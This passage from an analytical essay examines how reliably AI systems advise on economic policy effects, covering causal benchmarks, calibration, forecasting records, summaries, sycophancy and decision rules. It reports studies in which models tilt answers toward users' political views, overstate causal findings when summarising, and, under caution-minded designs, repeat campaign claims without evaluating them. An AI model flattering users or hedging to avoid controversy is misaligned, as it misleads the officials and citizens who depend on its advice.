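| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 96.3% | 94.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 79.8% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 74.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 67.6% | 51.7% |

The 26 three-way cases are more informative than the other 14, which were yes-or-no questions. The right answer to at least 13 of those 14 was no, so a model that always answered no would score at least 93%.

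Models differed too much to treat "AI" as one adviser, and the newest model was not the best. Prompt wording mattered as much. On the three-way cases, a plain question gave 72% accuracy on average. Asking the model to reason step by step about mechanisms and confounders raised accuracy to 93%, while falsely stating that analysts had agreed on "no effect" cut it to 34%. Telling the model it was an experienced econometrician lowered accuracy to 53%, mostly because it then answered "no significant change" too often. An official who mentions the expected answer in the question may therefore get that answer back.

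On the three-way cases, the models were right 69% of the time for counter-intuitive findings and 68% for obvious ones. This doesn't fit his argument that models struggle when evidence contradicts intuition, although step-by-step reasoning helped more with the obvious findings.

All 40 findings were prominent enough that the models' training data probably covered them. The test therefore measures whether a model repeats the accepted answer, which is useful only if that answer is right. For right-to-carry laws, He counts only "increase" as correct, and the models chose it 38% of the time. "Increase" is probably the best single answer today, but none of the options included the fact that experts had disagreed for decades. As He acknowledges, some of the answers are still disputed.

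*Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) describes a large replication project with similar success rates across economics, education, business, sociology and political science. A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was wrong. But if a benchmark treats every published finding as true, a model gets the best score by agreeing with all of them, and loses points when it rightly rates a weak study's finding as doubtful.

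### Ideological lean

On some questions, supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets expect different effects. For example, supporters of intervention may expect a higher minimum wage to leave hiring unchanged, while supporters of free markets may expect it to reduce hiring. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) used four language models to find 1,056 such questions in the EconCausal collection. The published result matched one side's expectation in 878 of them.

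They then tested 20 models, from GPT-4o-mini (2024) to Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). On average, the models were right 70.3% of the time when the result matched the interventionist expectation and 59.8% of the time when it matched the market expectation. Seventeen of the 20 models showed a gap in this direction, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, both from 2026, were slightly more accurate on results that matched market expectations.

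The gap could arise without any ideology, because the interventionist side was right in 57.7% of the 878 questions. Suppose a model has learned 30% of the answers and guesses the rest, choosing the interventionist side 57.7% of the time because that is how often that side is right in the literature. It would answer correctly on 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.577 = 70.4% of the questions where the interventionist side was right and 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.423 = 59.6% of the others. These figures almost exactly match the real averages.

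To rule out the possibility that the market-side questions were harder, Lee and colleagues matched 352 questions from each side by subject and difficulty. A gap of 9.5 points remained. But a model that guesses using the proportions it learned from the full literature would still show the same kind of gap on a balanced set.

The direction of the errors on all 878 questions is better evidence of a lean, since the guessing model would err equally often each way. For every 100 errors, the commercial models made about 2 more that favoured the interventionist expectation than the market one, and the open models made about 7 more. This suggests that most models lean slightly towards the interventionist expectation, but far less than the accuracy gap implies.

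The accuracy gap was 20 points in health care, 15 in welfare and 1 in trade. Models may have a stronger ideological bias on health care than on trade, or published studies may support intervention more often in health care. Comparing the direction of errors within each field would help distinguish these explanations.

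## Setting how confident the advice should be

Suppose a finance ministry asks an AI system about a tax reform. The system gives two 80% ranges, one for next year's economic growth and one for how much the reform will add to that growth. People can later check the first range against published figures, but never the second, because no one can observe what growth would have been without the reform.

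The system has given 200 ranges of these two kinds. Of the 150 that people could later check, 120 contained the result, matching the stated 80%. The other 50 were about policy effects, and anywhere from none to all of them may have contained the true effect. Coverage over all 200 is therefore between 60% (120/200) and 85% (170/200). Checking another thousand growth forecasts would not show how many of the 50 contained the true effect. To trust those 50 ranges, the ministry has to assume that the system estimates effects as well as it forecasts outcomes.

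### Why the best score goes to honest probabilities

A *proper scoring rule* grades forecasts so that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. The most common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that unemployment will fall. The table shows the expected Brier score for four probabilities the forecaster could state, and the expected score under a rule that doesn't square the difference between forecast and outcome.

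| Stated probability | Brier score if unemployment falls | If it does not | Expected Brier score | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier score is best at 70%, the honest answer. The plain difference is best at 100%, so it rewards exaggeration. In general, if the forecaster believes *q* and states *f*, the expected Brier score is

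q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term is luck, which no statement can reduce. The other term is zero only when *f* equals *q*.

Developers who train a model on scored forecasts may correct its overconfidence about elections but not about reforms, because forecasts of a reform's effect never get such a score.

### What AI forecasters have earned

AI systems now have a very good record of forecasting events that people can check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

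The comparison has weaknesses, some of which the institute points out. The human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams forecast better. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but both points are fair.

Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters see the current market price for these. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price, and that none demonstrably beat it after correcting for the number of tests. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. Nobody runs a market on what growth would have been without a tax reform, so a system that depends on such prices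 won't have their help when it estimates policy effects.

Competitions run by the forecasting platform Metaculus use current human forecasts. In summer 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That lead is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), and is down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, AI agents held five of the top ten places in late August (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). AI agents finished first and second in September (AFP, 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*).

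A ministry can therefore take a leading AI forecaster's probability for next year's unemployment about as seriously as a very good human's.

### How an accurate forecast can mislead a government

A government choosing a policy may ask for two forecasts, one if it adopts the policy and one if it does not, and treat the difference as the policy's effect. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* shows how misleading this can be. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI-caused disaster costing more than $1 billion. The forecast was 62% if Congress paused the training of frontier AI systems before the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not.

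The model's estimate of the chance of such a law was only 1.5%. Its explanation was that Congress would hardly pass one unless some shock had occurred, which would itself make large damages likely. The shock is therefore a confounder, and reading the result as an effect of the law would mean attributing to the pause an almost eightfold increase in the likelihood of disaster.

The following invented figures for 1,000 possible futures reproduce the two forecasts.

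| | Futures | Futures with the law | Risk with the law | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 20 | 14 | 66% | 80% |
| No shock | 980 | 1 | 6% | 7.5% |

The average risk is (14 × 66% + 1 × 6%) / 15 = 62% among the 15 futures with the law and 8% among the other 985. Yet the law lowers the risk whether or not there is a shock. If Congress passed it in all 1,000 futures, the overall risk would be 7.2%, compared with about 9% if it never did. Both of the model's forecasts could be perfectly calibrated, and comparing them would still give the wrong sign for the law's effect. If the law doesn't pass, nobody can check the 62% forecast against an outcome.

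*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes one remedy, which is to ask for a separate forecast under every combination of relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast, but an AI can easily make that many forecasts. This is the adjustment formula with forecasts in place of data, and it fails in the same way if the list of conditions leaves out a confounder. Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

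FutureSearch instead tells its system to imagine advising the person making the decision. It expects this to work when one specific person is deciding, supplies the context, will act soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A foundation considering a grant fits that description much better than a legislature does.

### Whether skill at forecasting events carries over

Forecasting events and forecasting effects require some of the same skills, such as finding base rates and not overreacting to one vivid case. The ranges that models gave in Vivalt's 2026 study also contained the effects found in trials about as often as they should have, but trials remove the confounders that make most national policies hard to judge.

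Simulated worlds offer another test because researchers can replay them with and without a policy. For this reason, IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations in its programme on counterfactual forecasting. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) did the same with 24 language models in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They replayed each simulated situation up to 1,000 times, so they knew the true probabilities and could measure (f − q)² directly.

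In one simulation, the models forecast an epidemic under vaccination campaigns of different sizes. More capable models did better, with a correlation of 0.67 between general capability and accuracy. Across all the simulations, the ranking of models agreed closely with two of three leaderboards for forecasting real events, which is evidence that the skill carries over to the real world to some degree.

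Other results were worse. In a strategy game, the models made a forecast, learned one true fact about the game's future, and forecast again. When the fact mattered, they moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the second forecast was no more accurate than the first. Ranges that should have contained 90% of the game's results contained between 22% and 77%, depending on the model. Lee and colleagues ran the models at the lowest reasoning setting available and gave them only a partial report of each situation, so current systems can probably do better.

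Research on shop prices shows why forecasting skill and knowledge of effects can separate. Suppose a retailer offers deeper discounts when it expects strong demand, and the data do not record that expectation. Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, show that a forecasting model then learns the slope

β − δ Var(ξ) / Var(log p),

where β is the true effect of price on sales, *p* is the price, ξ is the unrecorded demand and δ is how strongly the retailer responds to it. If a 1% price rise really cuts sales by 2%, δ is 0.3 and the ratio of variances is 2, the model learns a fall of 2.6%. That slope gives good forecasts, because low prices really did coincide with high sales. More weeks of data only make the model surer of the 2.6%.

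They then tested several models on simulated sales with known price effects. The table gives two sets of results for TabICLv2, a neural network for tabular data.

| | Error in forecasting sales | Error in predicting the effect of a price change |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 40.9% | 7.7% |
| TabICLv2 with instruments added as ordinary columns | 35.4% | 17.9% |
| Assuming that a price change has no effect | – | 14.4% |

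Anyone choosing between the two versions by forecasting record would pick the one that is worse than assuming no effect. A language model might avoid this mistake by accounting for why the retailer cut its prices, but we couldn't tell from its record on elections whether it does.

A good record of predicting events is a reason to trust how a system handles chance and incomplete information. It is little evidence that the system can account for confounders or judge whether results will hold in new places, so an adviser should allow for those errors separately.

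### Building a range step by step

Suppose a study from another country finds that a programme raised employment by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1. If the errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range extends 1.28 standard errors either way:

4 ± 1.28 × 1 = 2.7 to 5.3.

This allows only for sampling error. The study was not randomized, so its design may also have biased the result. Suppose that studies of this kind typically miss by 2 points for that reason, in either direction. Suppose also that effects in two countries typically differ by 3 points. If the three errors are independent, their squares add:

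√(1² + 2² + 3²) = √14 = 3.74.

The 80% range becomes 4 ± 1.28 × 3.74, or −0.8 to 8.8.

| Errors included | Standard deviation | 80% range | Chance that the programme helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 1.00 | 2.7 to 5.3 | over 99.9% |
| Sampling and design | 2.24 | 1.1 to 6.9 | 96% |
| Sampling, design and transport | 3.74 | −0.8 to 8.8 | 86% |

The best estimate is still 4, and the programme probably helps. But if an adviser reports 2.7 to 5.3 as an 80% range for the new country, that range will contain the true effect only about 27% of the time. A much larger study would barely narrow the final range, which would still run from −0.6 to 8.6 even with no sampling error.

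The standard error comes from the study itself. To estimate design bias, researchers can compare non-randomized studies with randomized trials of the same programmes, or check how large an effect the method produces in placebo tests. For transport, they can use collections such as Vivalt's to estimate how much true effects vary between places. If true effects have a standard deviation of 2.1 across places, the difference between two places has a standard deviation of 2.1 × √2, or about 3. An AI system could replace much of the guessing by assembling such comparisons for many designs and programmes.

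The two errors may not be independent. If researchers study a programme in a place where everyone expects it to succeed, the study's design and the choice of place may both exaggerate its effect. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the range widens to −1.7 to 9.7. If studies of this kind are known to overstate effects by 1 point on average, the adviser should also lower the estimate from 4 to 3.

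### When there is no figure to put in

No earlier cases of a country leaving the euro exist from which to estimate a typical error. An adviser can still state limits on the possible errors and calculate bounds from them. For example, if the employment study's design bias is at most 3 points either way and the difference between countries is at most 5, the range of 2.7 to 5.3 widens to −5.3 to 13.3.

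Bounds don't make the middle of the range any likelier than the ends, and turning them into a probability is a mistake. In the table of 200 countries, the bounds without assumptions ran from −0.30 to +0.70. Someone who treats every value in that range as equally likely will conclude that the policy has a 70% chance of helping. That 70% comes from the assumption of equal likelihood, not from the table. An AI system can always produce a probability when asked for one, so a user should ask which data or past cases it came from.

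### Incredible certitude

Official forecasts often leave out the range. Charles Manski calls this *incredible certitude*, and in a VoxEU column he gives an example from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills before Congress would cost. In a March 2010 letter, the CBO wrote that two health-care bills would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. It expressed no uncertainty about this figure, though the bills would change incentives for employers, insurers, hospitals and patients all at once.

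A net figure like this is especially sensitive to errors in its components. If a bill adds $900 billion of spending and saves $1,000 billion, it reduces the deficit by $100 billion, but that reduction disappears if the savings turn out 10% smaller. Manski quotes the economist Alan Auerbach, who wrote that one could often honestly report a tax estimate twice or half as large. For the $138 billion figure, that would mean a range of $69 billion to $276 billion.

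Manski proposes that the CBO publish a low and a high score for each bill, and use a fixed convention to pick a number between them when the rules require a single score. British practice is already closer to this. Since 1996, the Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as fan charts, which show how probable different outcomes are, and government departments must give upper and lower figures for the costs and benefits of proposed laws.

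The usual argument against giving ranges is that officials need one number. President Lyndon Johnson is said to have told an economist, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number". Elmendorf (2014), then the CBO's director, made a more careful case in *Communicating Uncertainty in Budgetary and Economic Estimates*. He argued that Congress's budget rules require point estimates, that the CBO often lacks a sound basis for a range, and that when it does publish one, people tend to cite whichever part they prefer.

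The budget rules are a good reason to publish a point estimate, but Manski's proposal already includes one. Lacking a basis for a range is a poor reason to omit it, because an office that can't tell how far off its estimate might be has even less reason to report the estimate alone. Selective quotation is a real drawback, but the CBO published a range anyway in 2014, when it estimated that a $10.10 minimum wage would reduce employment by 500,000 jobs, with a likely range from a very slight decrease to a loss of one million.

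False certainty also does harm. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, an online randomized trial of COVID-19 vaccine announcements, concluded that certainty can help at first but do damage in the long run if the evidence does not justify it. Officials who want a plain yes or no can define in advance how sure they need to be before calling something safe, as *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* explains for food safety. Scientists can then answer without qualification.

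In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) concludes that certitude has appeal in limited contexts at most. Language models are trained on many official letters and news stories that give only a point estimate, so a model may repeat the $138 billion figure as a finding unless the user asks for the range.

### Checks that need no right answer

Some faults in an AI system's confidence can be detected even when nobody knows a policy's true effect. However, a system can pass every check for these faults and still be consistently wrong.

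The easiest check is to ask the same question in several ways. If a system gives a 70% chance that a rent cap lowers rents, it should give 30% when someone asks whether rents would stay the same or rise. If it answers 45%, its probabilities add up to 115% and at least one of them is wrong. The user can also ask, as He did, what would have happened without the policy. Other kinds of counterfactual forecasts have no true future to be compared with either, so *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* (2026) also grades them on consistency, both with past data and with the stated condition.

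A second check is whether the system revises its answer when it learns that a study is weak. Suppose the effects of programmes like the one in the employment study average 1 point, with a standard deviation of 3. If the system takes the study's estimate of 4 at face value, with a standard error of 1, it should give a combined estimate of 3.7 and an 80% range of 2.5 to 4.9. The user then reveals that participants selected themselves, which adds a possible bias with a standard deviation of 2 points. The estimate should fall to about 2.9, and the range should widen to between 0.6 and 5.2. The system fails the check if it mentions self-selection but doesn't change its numbers.

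It should also ignore irrelevant news, such as a change in the study's page layout. In a pilot for an earlier version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy stayed about the same when it was given a condition that contained no information, but its forecasts became much worse when the condition was a real change of government in the game.

Finally, the user can include questions whose right answer is "no effect" or "unknown". The "no effect" questions matter because the models tested on EconCausal recognised few null results. To test for "unknown", the user can give the system only the table of 200 countries and see whether it declines to name an effect. A system that answers "unknown" to everything would pass this test, so the list also needs questions that good evidence has settled, such as whether bed nets reduce malaria.

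## Wording the advice and deciding under remaining doubt

An AI system may estimate a sound range for a policy's effect and still mislead an official through its wording. *Overclaiming* means stating a causal conclusion more strongly or more generally than the evidence supports. It often results from changes too small for most readers to notice, such as replacing "was associated with" with "lowers".

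### How summaries broaden findings

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles with 4,900 summaries of them by ten language models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people instead of those in the study, put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of the original medical abstracts, 20% had broad conclusions. The table gives the share for summaries of the same abstracts.

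| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also said to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common in every model here except Claude.

The paper overstates the size of the problem by presenting ratios of odds as ratios of probabilities. It reports that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain broad conclusions, but a share of 20% can't rise more than fivefold. It also reports that models were "nearly five times" as likely as expert human summarisers to broaden a conclusion. If 30% of the experts' summaries were broad, that odds ratio would imply about 68% for the models, a little over twice as many.

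The standard is also strict, because changing "did not significantly increase" to "does not significantly increase" counts as much as making an unsupported recommendation. In Peters and Chin-Yee's breakdown for the four older models, at most 5% of summaries turned a description into a recommendation.

Some of the changes were more serious than a change of tense. One abstract reported that each extra healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of diabetes among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The paper lists this as a change from past to present tense, but it also turns an association into a cause. Women with healthier habits may also have higher incomes or better medical care, so the abstract's statement could be true even if ChatGPT-4o's is false.

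Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may have learned this habit from text written by scientists and science reporters. They cite several studies in which both groups often exaggerated findings. In their own comparison, the expert summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but specialists had written those summaries for other specialists.

All ten models are now well behind the best systems, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. But a ministry can easily repeat the test by asking its own system to summarize 20 papers that its staff know well, then counting how many summaries make a finding more general or more causal than the paper did.

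### One question, three answers

Suppose a city already caps rents in large apartment buildings, and its council asks an AI system whether extending the cap to small buildings would help tenants stay in their homes. The three answers below draw on Diamond and colleagues' study of San Francisco and Kholodilin's counts of rent control studies, and the first answer is stronger than this evidence supports.

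> Rent control works. Research shows that it makes tenants nearly 20% more likely to stay in their homes, so the council should extend it to small buildings.

The second hedges until nothing is left.

> Experts disagree about the effects of rent control. Some studies find that it benefits tenants, while others raise concerns about housing supply. The effects depend heavily on local conditions, so the council may wish to weigh all perspectives.

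The third attaches each doubt to a particular claim.

> Extending the cap would probably help a few in every hundred current tenants stay, and would probably leave fewer homes for rent. The closest precedent is San Francisco, which extended rent control to small, older buildings in 1994. Five to ten years later, 21 or 22 in every hundred tenants in those buildings were still at their address, compared with 18 in similar but newer buildings that the law didn't cover. The law caused this gap if the two groups of tenants would otherwise have moved equally often. That is plausible, because only a building's age determined whether the law covered it, but nobody can confirm it. On a similar assumption, the law reduced the number of renters in the affected buildings by about 15% of its 1994 level. Most studies of other places also find that rent control helps tenants stay and reduces rental housing,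 but the size of these effects may differ here. A reasonable 80% range for this city is 1 to 6 more tenants staying in every hundred. The loss of rental homes should be smaller if the new law also restricts redevelopment and sales to owner-occupiers. If market rents are rising no faster than the cap allows, the cap will do little for tenants. Whether to extend it depends on how the council weighs current tenants against people who will need a home later.

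The first answer broadens the evidence in all three ways that Peters and Chin-Yee counted. It generalizes from one ballot measure to "rent control", states a result from the 1990s and 2000s in the present tense, and turns a finding into a recommendation. "Nearly 20%" is the relative increase, which a councillor could easily mistake for 20 tenants in every hundred. The word "works" also leaves out rental supply.

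Every sentence in the second answer is true, but would be equally true if the San Francisco study had found the opposite. The sentences would still make sense with "school vouchers" in place of "rent control" and "pupils" in place of "tenants". The answer also understates what researchers know, since 25 of Kholodilin's 26 studies of mobility found that people moved less under rent control.

The third answer states what researchers observed, the assumption needed to interpret it causally, how far it applies to this city and what would change the answer. Its range is 3.5 ± 1.28 × 2, where the 2 is an invented allowance for the combined errors from sampling, study design and applying the result to this city. It is much longer than the first answer, but a councillor who reads only the opening sentence still learns the direction and rough size of the benefit, and the main drawback.

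### A checklist for an AI's answer

| What a good answer contains | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The policy, the alternative, the place, the people, the outcome and the date | The policy "works" or "fails" |
| The comparison behind the estimate | Only what happened after the policy began |
| The assumption that makes it causal, and how it could be false | "Studies show" |
| The size of the effect and the starting level | A percentage change alone |
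| Places where the policy did badly | Only famous successes |
| The number of analyses the system ran, if it ran its own | One result and no log |
| A reason to expect a similar effect here | A foreign estimate, unchanged |
| A range that allows for bias and for the new setting | The original study's margin of error |
| A fact that would change the conclusion | Nothing would change it |
| The same effect when the user states the opposite opinion | An answer that follows the user's view |

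The table is more useful for rejecting bad answers than for proving good ones, since an unnoticed confounder would pass every row.

### What developers ask of their models

The leading developers publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI listed "Seek the truth together" among its principles when it announced an earlier version. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists rules from an earlier version instructing models to take an objective point of view, state assumptions, express uncertainty and avoid sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

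Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution*, a third-party summary, lists honesty norms that include being calibrated and avoiding "epistemic cowardice", which means giving vague answers to stay out of controversy. Read literally, these norms rule out both the overconfident and the vague answers about rent control.

Models do not always follow their developers' guidelines. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the document's ideals. OpenAI noted that users and developers could override most of the guidelines in the earlier version, so a ministry that buys an advice tool from another company should ask what instructions that company has added.

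Caution can make an AI's advice worse. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, a post on the Free Systems blog, reports that in a study of voting advice in Japan, systems designed to avoid accusations of bias often repeated political claims instead of evaluating them. The models also received too much of the campaigns' own material, because news organisations increasingly block the programs that collect text for AI while some campaign websites remain open. Better judgement could correct some of this, but it would not give the models access to the blocked reporting.

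### Advice that pleases the person asking

People often act on what AI systems tell them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a British randomized trial with 2,302 participants. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being. *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that gave households access to a chatbot that helped with property tax appeals. The share who appealed without a human agent rose from 41.4% to 50.5%, with a smaller rise among less-advantaged households.

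The advice also depends on who asks. *AI Financial Advice* gave GPT-5.2 questions about saving and investing written by a representative sample of people. The model recommended putting a different share of savings into stocks for men than for women. About two thirds of the difference arose because men and women wrote different prompts, and the rest arose because the advice changed when the same person was labelled as a man or a woman.

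An AI system may also vary its answers to suit the user's politics. *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) describes a Brazilian study in which all 21 models tested shifted their answers toward the user's political leaning. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses a mathematical model to analyse the incentive to do this. In the model, the AI knows more than the user about some relevant fact and aims both to be accurate and to leave the user feeling well served, so it tilts its message toward what the user would like to believe.

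In a simplified example, a rent cap reduces rental supply by 2%, and the AI reports half of the true effect, shifted by 2 percentage points in the direction the user would like. A supporter of the cap hears that supply will rise by 1% (−1 + 2), and an opponent hears that it will fall by 3% (−1 − 2). If both believe the AI, they end up further apart than the facts justify and disagree even about whether the cap raises or lowers supply.

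A supporter who understands the tilt can subtract the 2 points and double what remains, which gives the correct −2%. But if imprecise wording can make the same finding come out a point higher or lower, doubling makes that a two-point error, and the supporter can only conclude that the effect is between −4% and 0. This illustrates a result in the summary of the model that The Living Library reprints: sophisticated users can filter out the predictable tilt but still learn less, because the AI's messages respond less to the facts.

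In the model, the distortion matters most when people's preferences and expectations diverge, as with a mayor who wants a cap but fears it will reduce supply. Egorov and Sonin show that varying preferences and expectations separately can reveal how much an AI's answers respond to the facts. A user can ask the same question four times, once for each combination of wanting the cap or not and expecting it to reduce supply or not. The estimated effect on supply should be the same each time.

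An experiment suggests that people cope with sycophantic chatbots better than many researchers feared. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investments, forecasts and support for public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided after chatting with an ordinary chatbot, after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or without a chat.

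The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer together than people who had not chatted. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that AI advice would push such users further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot brought users together less, but did not leave them further apart than people who had not chatted.

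Two people's views can become more similar while both are still wrong, but accuracy did improve by 0.12 SD on the tasks with a correct answer. Participants also became more confident in their decisions, even on tasks with no correct answer. This is a reason for care when advising on policy effects, because a user may become more confident without being able to check the advice.

Researchers disagree about whether the market will reduce sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) argues that developers have had little incentive to reduce it because users prefer it. Conlon and Schwardmann, however, found that users rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable, and saw no trend toward greater sycophancy across 102 other models. Both could be right if users like about as much flattery as they now get. People's choices also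 converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments, so officials should ask for the best case against the policy they favour.

### Choosing between two uncertain policies

Uncertainty about a policy's effect is not in itself a reason to do nothing, since keeping the current policy also has uncertain results. When an adviser can give bounds on a policy's effect but no probabilities, one rule for choosing is *minimax regret*. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best available option would have, and the rule picks the choice with the smallest worst-case regret.

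Suppose a city has 1,200 unemployed people to place on training courses. Course A is familiar and would add between 2 and 4 jobs for every 100 participants. Course B is new and might add as many as 9 jobs per 100, or reduce the number by 1 because it takes up time people would have spent looking for work. If everyone takes A, regret is greatest when A adds 2 jobs per 100 and B would have added 9. The regret is then 7 per 100, or 84 jobs. If everyone takes B, regret is greatest when B loses 1 job per 100 and A would have added 4. The regret is then 5 per 100, or 60 jobs.

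The city can also split the places. If a share *s* of the participants takes B, the greatest possible regret per 100 people is the larger of

7(1 − s) and 5s.

The two are equal when *s* is 7/12, which puts 700 people on B and 500 on A.

| Choice | Jobs added in the worst case | Jobs added in the best case | Greatest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on A | 24 | 48 | 84 jobs |
| Everyone on B | −12 | 108 | 60 jobs |
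| 500 on A, 700 on B | 3 | 83 | 35 jobs |

Minimax regret therefore favours the split. A more cautious rule, which picks the option with the best worst case, favours putting everyone on A. A council may prefer that rule if it thinks causing someone to lose a job is worse than failing to help someone find one. Minimax regret also ignores how likely the extremes are, so a council with good evidence about likelihood should base its decision on that evidence instead. Adding a third option can also change which of the first two minimax regret ranks higher, which is another weakness.

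Some decisions, such as whether to leave a currency union, can't be split. For these, if each option's effect could lie anywhere within its range, the rule picks the option with the higher midpoint. Here that is B, with a midpoint of 4 against 3 for A. The choice therefore depends heavily on the bounds. If B could eliminate as many as 4 jobs per 100, its greatest regret would rise to 96 jobs and A would be the better single choice. The council's time is best spent finding out how many jobs B could eliminate.

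### Creating the missing data

Splitting the places also lets the city learn which course is better, provided a lottery decides who takes which. If about half of the participants find work, the standard error of the difference between the two courses after one year is

√(0.25/700 + 0.25/500) = 0.029,

or 2.9 percentage points. The true difference could be anything from 5 points in A's favour to 7 in B's. One year's results would probably reveal a difference of 7 points but not one of 2. After four years of similar groups, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points. Meanwhile, the city can move places to whichever course is doing better. Manski calls this approach adaptive diversification.

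A government that plans to introduce a policy everywhere can use a *staged rollout*, in which places start at different times. If a lottery sets the order, the government can learn from the places still waiting what would have happened without the policy. If it starts with volunteers instead, it again compares willing places with unwilling ones, as in the table of 200 countries. Governments often lack the money or staff to start everywhere at once, so the lottery need not delay help overall.

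The comparison ends when the last place joins, so a rollout that finishes in two years can't measure effects that take ten. The government can reduce this problem by leaving a few places out for longer, but that delays any benefit to them. People who know the policy is coming may also act early. Landlords, for example, may sell before a rent cap reaches their town.

### When asking for proof delays action

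Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demands for strong evidence can be a way to avoid acting. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer called the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, described the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

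A government that acted only on randomized trials would never have regulated cigarettes, because nobody has run a trial that assigned some people to smoke for decades.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and weak evidence can be a reason to postpone them. *Process* rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks and report incidents. They argue that weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing information, and they propose 15 such measures. Like a staged rollout, process rules let a government learn while it acts, and it can also use them for dangers that no one could test by lottery.

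The historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem. In all four cases that Casper and colleagues list (tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change), the danger proved real. Geddes found the same problem in studies of successful economies. To judge how often demands for evidence do harm, we would also need cases in which a feared danger turned out to be small and waiting saved money. The case for process rules doesn't depend on these examples, but it does require that the rules cost little. Casper and colleagues call the cost of mistakenly requiring some companies to register "practically negligible" without measuring it.

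The cost of a rule affects how much evidence a government should require. Suppose a rule would prevent $50 million of harm if a danger is real and nothing if it is not. If the rule costs $1 million, the greatest possible regret is $1 million from adopting it and $49 million from waiting. If it costs $30 million, those figures are $30 million and $20 million. A government using minimax regret would therefore adopt the first rule but not the second, even with the same evidence about the danger.
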